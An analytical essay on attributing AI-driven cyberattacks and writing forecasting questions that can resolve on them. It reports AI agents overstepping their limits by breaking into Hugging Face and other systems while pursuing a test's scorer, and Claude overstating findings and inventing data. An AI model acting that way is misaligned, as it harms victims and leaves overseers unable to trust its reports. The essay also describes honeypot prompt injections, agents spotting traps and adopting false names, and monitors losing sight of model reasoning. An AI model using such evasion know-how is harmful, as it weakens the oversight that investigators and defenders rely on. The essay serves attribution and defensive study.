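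For several days, readers had an accurate description of what PromptLock did but didn't know who had made it or why. ESET's technical findings have held up, and it still calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. But ESET couldn't tell from the code who had made it or why, because a prototype and a criminal's tool can be identical. It learned that PromptLock was a university experiment only because the creators got in touch, which a criminal would be very unlikely to do. A question on whether criminals would use AI-powered ransomware by the end of August 2025 could easily have resolved Yes because of that experiment.

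### An agent that exposed its own logs

Investigators got a much better view of an attack in 2026, by luck. That July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran the DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, a harness (software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands). The hacker sent the agent orders over Telegram. After one order, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet, including the agent's session logs.

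A session from 7 May shows the agent changing targets. It began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. One had a vulnerable version, but the agent couldn't break in. It wrote in its notes that the number it could exploit was "probably 0" and proposed looking for flaws that affected more systems. It then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 Chinese systems running n8n, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions, but its attacks failed again.

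Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first task. Some may have existed, since the hacker had deleted other files before the researchers saw the server. But the agent's notes explain the move from Langflow to n8n quite well without further instructions, because each step follows from what the agent had just found. This is stronger evidence that an AI system chose its own target than anything Anthropic published about GTG-1002.

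The damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from separate attacks that it classed as manual, in which the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The "manual" label is a little uncertain, because the hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to the folders used for developing attacks. The hacker had also set Codex not to store its responses on the computer, and Unit 42 found no Codex chat logs, so it couldn't tell how much Codex had helped.

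The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a quick, AI-written summary of the case, said that the hacker had used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems and linked the AI-driven attacks to data theft. Unit 42 had found only failed autonomous attacks, so a resolver who relied on the summary would have wrongly recorded a successful one.

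### What each kind of evidence can show

The records in these cases answer different questions, and different people hold them:

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | The company that runs the model | What an account sent to the model and what came back | The account may be under a false name, and the attacker may have used other models as well |
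| Prompts | The provider, the operator, or the malware itself | The goal and limits that the operator set | The operator may have lied to the model |
| Action records | The victim | Which commands ran, and in what order | A person, a script and an AI agent can all run the same commands |
| Timing | The provider and the victim | Whether a person could have checked each step | Ordinary software is fast too |
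| Written reasoning | The provider or the operator | Why the system says it took a step | The stated reason may not be the real one |

A victim normally has only records of what the attacker did and when. Hugging Face correctly recognised an AI attacker from such records, but it couldn't see the prompts. To show that nobody was giving the AI orders, an investigator needs every prompt from the attack and a way of knowing that none are missing.

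### Traps that try to tell an AI agent from a person

Victims can also set up honeypots, which are computers made to look vulnerable so that their owners can study whoever attacks them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) described one they built at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI.

Reworr and Volkov hid messages to language models in their servers' login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. This is prompt injection, planting text that tries to make a model follow a stranger's instructions. One message mentioned a secret command that worked only with the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program would ignore this, but a language model or a curious person might answer. Reworr and Volkov used response time to tell models from people. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while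 people needed several seconds to read and type.

The servers ran at ten internet addresses for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of these, about one in a million, looked like possible AI agents. Reworr and Volkov describe two of the eight. In both, the attacker obeyed the hidden message. One attacker had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. The other often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person, so at least one of the eight may have been a false alarm.

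The method could also miss real agents. An agent that ignored the hidden message would look like an ordinary program, and one that took longer to think would look like a person. The honeypot covered only SSH, a service for remote login. The eight detections show that such attackers probably existed by early 2025, but not how common they were. They also don't show that the agents operated without human supervision, because an agent that waits for approval before every serious step could still answer a riddle in under two seconds.

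By 2026, the hidden-message technique no longer worked well. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published prompt injection on five models in 30 runs and never got a model's true name. Every agent recognised the injection during its attack. In 12 of the 21 runs where the server's name hadn't already revealed that it was a trap, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap.

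The researchers instead use a trap that looks like office procedure. A server that seems to hold useful passwords won't open a connection until the caller names the model it runs on. It then requires written notes justifying the request, as a company might before changing an important system. The researchers compare the notes with samples from known models, which differ in wording and in the details they include. Using both the stated name and the writing style, they identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs on two such traps.

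Another trap correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. One of its methods was to leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and record when the caller timed out, since each harness has its own time limit.

The name an agent gives is, alone, poor evidence of its identity. In one run, an agent using the model Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names and gave its true name once. When researchers told agents to use a false name, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of a method that accepted the stated name fell from 95% to 8%.

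Accuracy fell much less when models were identified by writing style, from 81% to 77%, but that test covered only six models on a single task. In the wider test on the same trap, using style alone identified the right model only about half the time.

These traps identify the software, which helps link attacks, but they reveal little about who gave the orders. All the controlled tests used AI agents, so they don't show how often a trap would mistake a person for one. A person could also paste in notes that a model had written. Pasquini and colleagues have started a small deployment on the internet and report catching real attack attempts, including one by a DeepSeek model that they hadn't tested, but they can't easily check whether the identification is correct in a real attack.

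Attackers can also learn to spot traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking agent called Rouxii, which correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed what to look for, and in 19% when they didn't.

### Whose intent?

Even if investigators establish that an AI system picked the target, asking why could mean asking what the operator wanted, what task or reward the system had, or what aim the system stated in its reasoning.

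The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign wanted intelligence, but they told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They gave it small technical jobs that each looked harmless on their own. If Claude believed them, its reasoning may have focused on the client's safety, but Anthropic's report does not quote any of that reasoning. An investigator who had only the prompts, which contained the hackers' false story, might have concluded that this was an honest security test.

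In the Hugging Face break-in, the developer's purpose, the assigned task and the agents' aim also differed. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills, and the agents' task was to solve the test's problems. According to METR's researchers, the aim expressed in the agents' reasoning was mainly to learn how the scorer worked. No one at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so a question about "the intent behind the attack" has no single answer.

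Training can also make it harder to establish why a system acted. Developers train models partly by scoring their results, and a model may learn to do whatever raises the score, even if the developers intended something else. The score then explains the behaviour better than the written task does.

Investigators can test an explanation of why an AI system acted by asking what would have made it act differently. If Milo's agent targeted the pumps because the billing system was locked, it should leave the pumps alone when the billing system is open. Investigators can test this without settling whether an AI system can intend anything. Some people would object that it can't, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge this view and use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action.

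### Should written reasoning count as evidence?

Investigators have good reason to use an AI system's written reasoning, because the system writes it at the time, often before acting, and usually not for investigators. The text can include things that look bad, such as the doubts Mythos 5 wrote down before publishing harmful software. Investigators can also use it to distinguish between explanations that fit the same actions. From DeepSeek's commands alone, nobody could have told whether the agent had given up on Langflow by its own judgement or on the hacker's orders.

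Reasoning recorded during an attack is also better evidence than the system's answers afterwards. Pasquini and colleagues interviewed their agents after each attack. None of the agents had treated the request for a model name as hostile while attacking, but in the interviews two out of nine cited it as a reason for suspicion. The sample is tiny, but investigators should be cautious about treating a later explanation as a memory.

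The main objection is that the text may not describe what produced the action. A model might choose a step for one reason and write down a more respectable one. AI agents also make mistakes and invent things. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which misled its own operators. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack also contained falsified parts. Most agents gave a false name when instructed to, so an operator could presumably also instruct an agent to write down a false motive.

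Newer models' transcripts may reveal less about why the models acted. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. If the trend continues, investigators could have everything a model wrote and still learn less about its aims than METR's researchers learned from the Hugging Face transcripts.

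An agent's written reasoning is worth using when it leads to something investigators can check. If an agent writes that it needs a list of passwords and then opens the three files most likely to contain one, its stated aim and its actions support each other. A stated aim deserves little weight if no action matches it.

Investigators can also test a supposed motive by removing it and running the system again. In the Hugging Face case, that would mean telling the agents that the scorer looked only at their final answers. If the agents then stopped trying to break into other companies, METR's explanation would be much stronger. The researchers couldn't try this on the model behind most of the attack.

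### When the attacker runs a downloaded model

Most of the public evidence about GTG-1002 came from Anthropic's usage logs. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, those logs would not exist, and no provider could have warned the other victims or cut the hackers off. Investigators would have had to rely on the victims' records and whatever they could find on the hackers' computers, which the hackers could have wiped or altered first.

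A trap might still reveal which model the attackers used, but that would hardly narrow the list of suspects, just as recognizing Mirai in an attack hardly narrowed it once Mirai's code was public.

A provider may have logs even when a hacker uses a downloadable model. The hacker in Unit 42's case reached DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so investigators might be able to get records of the attacks if DeepSeek kept them and is willing to share them. The hacker was more careful with American tools and sent requests to Claude Code and Codex through a third party. Even so, by the time Unit 42 got in touch, OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes was involved.

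Investigators can sometimes learn what an AI system was told to do without a provider's records. PromptLock used an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run locally, which, as Tom's Hardware noted, avoids tracking through a provider's service. But PromptLock's makers had written the prompts into the program, so anyone with a copy could read the model's task.

An advantage of downloaded models is that investigators can run the same model themselves. With the original prompts and settings, they could repeat Milo's attack a hundred times and count how often the agent targeted the pumps. If it did so in 90 runs, Milo's story that the AI chose them would be plausible. If it never did, his story would be hard to believe. But if Milo had wiped the prompts along with the logs, investigators couldn't repeat the attack, and could neither confirm his story nor disprove it.

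## How can AI questions be worded so that they resolve on time?

A question about an AI incident is easier to resolve if the writer asks separately what happened, whether an AI system did it, whether a person was directing the system, and what the aim was. The criteria should also name the sources that count and allow time after the deadline for evidence to arrive. Few published questions do all of this, and several are unclear about whether the 2026 break-ins count.

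### What published questions ask for

One of the most detailed questions was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It would resolve Yes only if an attack disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country and a government, major security company or similar body attributed it to a state or state-backed group in "a formal assessment with reasonable confidence". The standard for the AI's role was much lower, since a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough.

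For the question to resolve Yes, the attack and its attribution both had to come before 1 July 2026. Anthropic took about two months to go public after it detected the GTG-1002 campaign, so at that pace an attack detected in May or June would have missed the deadline. The question resolved No. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents didn't count, because no state was behind them.

They fit Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* much better. This market copies a Metaculus question, and its background text explains "independently" as "without human guidance". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, which looks like a Yes. OpenAI had set them a hacking test and switched off some safeguards, but that seems a weak reason against a Yes, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen the victim. It isn't clear whether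 either platform has resolved the question since July.

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks for a date. In November 2025 its 16 forecasters gave a median of 20 November 2028 and a 25% chance of a date before 8 April 2027. A resolver acting on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI named its models as the cause, could have answered "July 2026". Nine days later Anthropic disclosed break-ins going back to April. A question about the first event of its kind therefore needs to allow time for earlier events to come to light, even if nobody disputes the cause.

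Manifold's *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, also copied from Metaculus, has unusually precise criteria. An AI system must copy itself to at least 50 devices without continued human control. At least one copy must make further copies, and at least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest. The 2026 incidents don't meet these criteria on present evidence. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 servers at one company, and software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 computers, but in neither case did a model copy itself.

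The agents could only have copied themselves if they had taken their model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* asks whether anyone will confirm that the agents took any of OpenAI's weights. In September 2026 the forecast was 7%, which is the chance both that they took some and that someone will confirm it before 2027.

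Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage "directly attributable" to an AI system's uncontrolled behaviour, and it excludes misuse by people. The Hugging Face break-in could well count as a loss of control, but Hugging Face gave no figure for its losses when it disclosed the attack.

Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* would be harder to judge. The AI system must be deployed in the real world and must have broken in without being told to. OpenAI's research prototype wasn't deployed, though GPT-5.6 Sol was. Qualifying targets include non-public stores of severe cyber exploits, and some of the datasets the agents opened may have held solutions to hacking tests. An official body must also describe the breach as serious, which may depend on who made the model. Schneier thinks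 the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* has the loosest wording. It counts any leading model "not trained to cause harm" that causes or attempts significant harm. It excludes a model that a student deliberately trains to break out of sandboxes, and a trader could argue that the exclusion should also cover agents taking a hacking test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's did, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is trying to evade human control. A resolver who adopted Hammond's definition would conclude that no rogue AI incident has happened yet.

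| Question | Sources that count | Deadline | Latest forecast or result | Do the 2026 break-ins count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed AI attack on infrastructure | Governments, major security companies and similar bodies | Before 1 July 2026, attribution included | 4%; resolved No | No |
| Independent unauthorised access | Public reports | Before 2033 | 88% in April 2025 | Probably |
| Self-replication | "Credible sources" | Before 2030 | 82% in April 2025 | No |
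| Loss of control costing over $100 million | Incident databases, court and company filings, major news outlets | End of 2026, documentation included | 25% in May 2026 | Not on present evidence |
| Access to restricted systems | Official reports, or major news outlets citing them | End of 2045 | 61% | Unclear |
| "Rogue AI" incident | Public reports, or the creator's own knowledge | By 2029 | 89% in July 2025 | Probably, but traders could dispute it |

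Some questions remain unresolved long after forecasting closes. In May 2023, Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when someone would first use an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. Forecasting closed after four weeks, but two years later the 43 forecasters still had no answer.

### Ask about something everyone can see

A writer can drop the attribution condition. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely*, asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster of that size to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved No. Without the attribution condition, it would have depended only on whether such a disaster had happened, which a resolver could have checked using published damage estimates.

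The visible event that resolves a question can also be an announcement. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves Yes if one of four companies discloses a cyberattack and says it believes someone stole a model's weights. It can resolve Yes without anyone proving the theft or identifying the thief.

People who worry about AI could object to a forecast of expensive disasters in general. Human hackers can cause those too, so the forecast might barely change if AI systems became much more dangerous. The announcement market's price, meanwhile, could fall just because AI companies became more secretive.

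Question writers can partly meet this objection by choosing events that indicate the danger, not just events that are easy to count. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* comes from a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk. It resolves on credible reports of specific events, such as AI systems freezing assets, but somebody still has to establish that an AI system was responsible. The objection applies to most single substitutes, which is a good reason to ask about the cause as well, in a separate question.

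### Split the question

Suppose forecasters think there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack will stop the pumps at a waterworks next year. If that happens, they give a 30% chance that an AI agent carried out the attack and, if so, a 50% chance that no person chose the pumps as the target. The chance of all three is 1.5%. Readers who saw only the 1.5% figure couldn't tell whether forecasters thought such attacks were rare or that people would usually be in charge.

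Forecasters already face this problem. An automated account created a Manifold market on whether an AI agent would find a security flaw autonomously. The account argued that getting someone to credit the agent as the discoverer, and not as a researcher's tool, was harder than finding a flaw, and that this kept the price under 50%. Separate questions on discovery and credit would have shown whether other traders agreed.

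The drawback of splitting is that the questions about the cause matter only if the event happens. In the waterworks example, the platform would annul the question about the AI agent 90% of the time, and the question about who chose the pumps 97% of the time. People may put little thought into a forecast that will probably never be scored. These annulments don't hide any attacks, though, since they happen when there was no attack or when people carried it out.

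### Say whose word counts

Resolution criteria should name the accepted sources and specify how certain those sources must be. Accrue's *Will the US conduct a cyberattack on Iran by March 31?* reproduces the rules of a market that accepted either an official American acknowledgement or "a broad consensus of credible reporting". Under the same rules, a question about Stuxnet could have been resolved only through the consensus of reporting.

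Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning each condition must be more likely true than not. This is a sensible standard for facts that nobody can prove beyond doubt. A stricter standard can be almost impossible to meet. Manifold's *Before 2030, will an AI system scam someone* requires confirmation that the AI system had no explicit instruction to run the scam, and the best evidence for that is usually in the operator's records.

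The source that a question names can also be wrong. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-written database entry, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 22 July, nine days after it ended. A question with a 15 July deadline that relied on this entry would have resolved incorrectly.

Two good sources can also disagree. According to The Record, OpenAI said that its agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face said that the attack began with a malicious dataset. The criteria could give priority to the victim's account of how an attacker got in, and to the developer's account of what instructions the AI system had.

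Accepting only a short list of sources makes mistakes less likely but can exclude the person who finds the answer. The RAND question accepted governments, security companies and the security divisions of technology companies as sources. Krebs, the journalist who identified Mirai's makers, would not have counted.

Questions could also use a published scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. A question could ask whether the institute will rate any incident higher by a certain date. That would be quick to resolve, but forecasters would have to predict one organisation's judgement, and the institute could change its scale.

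### Allow time for the evidence, then let a panel decide

The criteria can set one date for the event and a later one for the evidence. The Manifold market on damage to a major company uses the same date for both. It covers incidents at any time in 2026, but its creator will consider only evidence that people post in the comments before the market closes on 31 December. If an AI agent wrecked a company's records on 29 December, traders would have only two days to post evidence of it.

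A two-year grace period would have covered the first public identification of Stuxnet's sponsors and the guilty pleas of Mirai's makers, but not the plea over the attack on Dyn or Bowden's article on Conficker. A grace period also delays scoring, though only when a possible case is still open at the deadline.

Someone must still be available to resolve a question when its attribution period ends. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, and its website is now a read-only archive. If its question had allowed attribution until mid-2028, it's unclear who would have resolved it.

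If the evidence is still unclear when a question closes, a panel can decide the answer. *Long list of AI questions* words some questions so that they resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council". Panels cost money, and their members can all make the same mistake. A panel on the Sony hack might have got it wrong if it had met in late 2014, when several prominent experts doubted the FBI's attribution. Organisers should choose the members before any incident and stop them from betting on the outcome.

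A panel that isn't sure needn't pretend to be. It can give a probability q, and the platform can score each forecast f as if the answer had been Yes with probability q:

score = q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, as with the ordinary Brier score. The last term is the same for everybody, so a forecaster does best by getting as close to q as possible. If the panel says 70%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.22 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.46.

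This removes the bias towards No if the panel is well calibrated. If AI systems were responsible in 70% of the cases to which the panel gives 70%, the resolutions will be correct on average.

But forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion, and if the truth never comes out, nobody can check whether the panel was accurate. A very cautious panel might also say 50% every time, which would tell forecasters little. Manifold's *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?* had a similar rule. If there was no clear result in time, the market would resolve to its creator's credence, and the creator promised not to trade. Several people who publish their reasons would be better than one person.

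### Can mandatory incident reports settle these questions?

In principle, laws that require AI developers to report incidents could provide an ideal source for resolving questions, because the company with the best records would have to give a government a dated account. The table compares two sets of European rules with the laws of California and New York. The California entries draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The New York entries draw on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

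| Rules | What developers must report | How soon | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities in the country where it happened | No duty to publish the reports |
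| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Serious incidents with the most advanced models, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but not the reports |
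| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports on AI safety from 2028 |

The main problem for forecasters is secrecy. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the text on CounselStack. State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must consider trade secrets and security first. Resolvers can't settle a yes-or-no question using a report they aren't allowed to read. The yearly summaries might eventually show that an incident happened, but their anonymised totals won't show whose model was responsible or what it was trying to do.

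The laws may not cover the incidents people forecast, either. New York's act covers death or injury caused by a loss of control or the theft of model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation and only if this makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents were undergoing an evaluation at the time. OpenAI might reasonably have concluded it had nothing to report under rules like these.

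The EU code fits the case better because it includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so if the code applied to its test, the five days would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI had already told the public by that date.

Reporting deadlines also don't start until a developer notices the incident, which took Anthropic about three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California allows 15 days after "discovery", while New York allows 72 hours after "determination". A company that took two months to determine what had happened might therefore still meet New York's shorter deadline.

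Reporting rules may also change while a question is open. According to Davis Polk, New York's new AI office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Astral Codex Ten notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a bill that would require developers to report critical incidents. Unless such a law makes at least a summary of each incident public, a company's own announcement will usually be more useful for resolving a question than its official report.

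### One question rewritten

The question "Will an AI system autonomously cause a major cyberattack by the end of 2027?" leaves the resolver to decide what "major" and "autonomously" mean, which source to use, and what happens if the evidence arrives in 2028.

In the version below, an attack must begin between 1 July 2026 and 31 December 2027. It counts as major if it infects at least a million devices, or if the attacker gets into at least two of an organisation's internal server clusters and steals credentials there.

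- **Event.** Before 1 January 2028, will the victim, a national cyber agency or a security company on a fixed list publicly say that an AI system carried out most of a major attack, or probably did? A later retraction doesn't change the answer.
- **Authorship.** By 31 December 2029, will an accepted source confirm that an AI system carried out most of the first attack to meet the Event criteria? Accepted sources are the system's developer or operator, a government agency that publishes its evidence, and outside researchers with access to the attack's records. If one of them shows that people did most of the work, the answer is No.
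- **Autonomy.** By the same date, will a court or outside researchers conclude from the records that no person chose the victim? The answer can be Yes even if a person set a general goal.
- **Intent.** By the same date, will a court or outside researchers conclude that the system's main aim was to do better at a task someone had given it? The operator's own aims don't matter here.

If Event resolves No, the platform annuls the other three. If Authorship is still open after 2029, a panel of five publishes a probability by 31 March 2030, and the question resolves to that number. Autonomy and Intent go to the same panel if necessary, but the platform annuls them unless Authorship has resolved Yes.

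Human hackers cause major attacks nearly every year, so a question about the attack alone would be too easy. The Event question therefore also includes a claim about AI. That claim might be false, since a company with weak passwords could prefer to blame an AI it couldn't have stopped. A separate question therefore covers whether the claim is confirmed.

To try the set on Conficker, all the dates have to move back by 18 years, and "hackers in Ukraine", the worm's probable authors, have to replace "an AI system". The Authorship question then asks whether they wrote the worm, Autonomy asks whether they acted without a sponsor, and Intent asks whether they wanted money. The table treats each incident as the first to qualify:

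| Question | Conficker | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Probably No, on 1 January 2010 | Yes on 16 July 2026 at the earliest, but open to dispute |
| Event | Yes, in late July 2009 | Yes, on 16 July 2026 |
| Authorship | A panel's probability, by 31 March 2012 | Yes, on 21 July 2026 |
| Autonomy | Annulled | Yes, on 26 August 2026 |
| Intent | Annulled | Yes, on 26 August 2026 |

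Under the original wording, a resolver at the end of 2009 would have had a few clues in Conficker's code and a statement from members of the working group that the worm probably came from Ukraine. Most resolvers would have chosen No for lack of proof, probably wrongly. Under the new wording, the same statement is enough for the Event question, because the worm had infected well over a million computers by then.

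The Authorship question would have been harder to resolve, because Ukraine's security service accused a gang of using the worm but not of writing it. The question would have gone to the panel. If the panel had put Ukrainian authorship at 75%, forecasters would have had a score after 40 months, whereas Bowden's article appeared only after 127. They would never have had a score for Autonomy or Intent, which seems right given how little anyone knows about what the worm was for.

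The original wording could have produced several answers for the Hugging Face breach. One resolver might have said Yes on 16 July, when the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system. Another might have waited until 21 July, when the model was identified and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported it. A third could have said No, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test or because the damage was too small to count as major.

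With the new wording, the Autonomy question depends only on who chose the victim. It could have resolved on 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues published their independent account of the agents' reasoning. The Intent question is broad enough to resolve Yes whether the agents wanted the test's answers or information about its scorer.

OpenAI chose which records the outside researchers could see, so a strict resolver might want more evidence before accepting their conclusions. The threshold for a major attack also reflects hindsight, since it is low enough to include the Hugging Face break-in. If readers who don't consider that break-in major set a higher threshold, no attack so far would qualify for any question in the set.

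If a criminal ran a downloaded model and then wiped the computer, the victim's report could still settle the Event question within days. But the Authorship question would probably go to the panel in 2030, which would have little evidence to judge it by.
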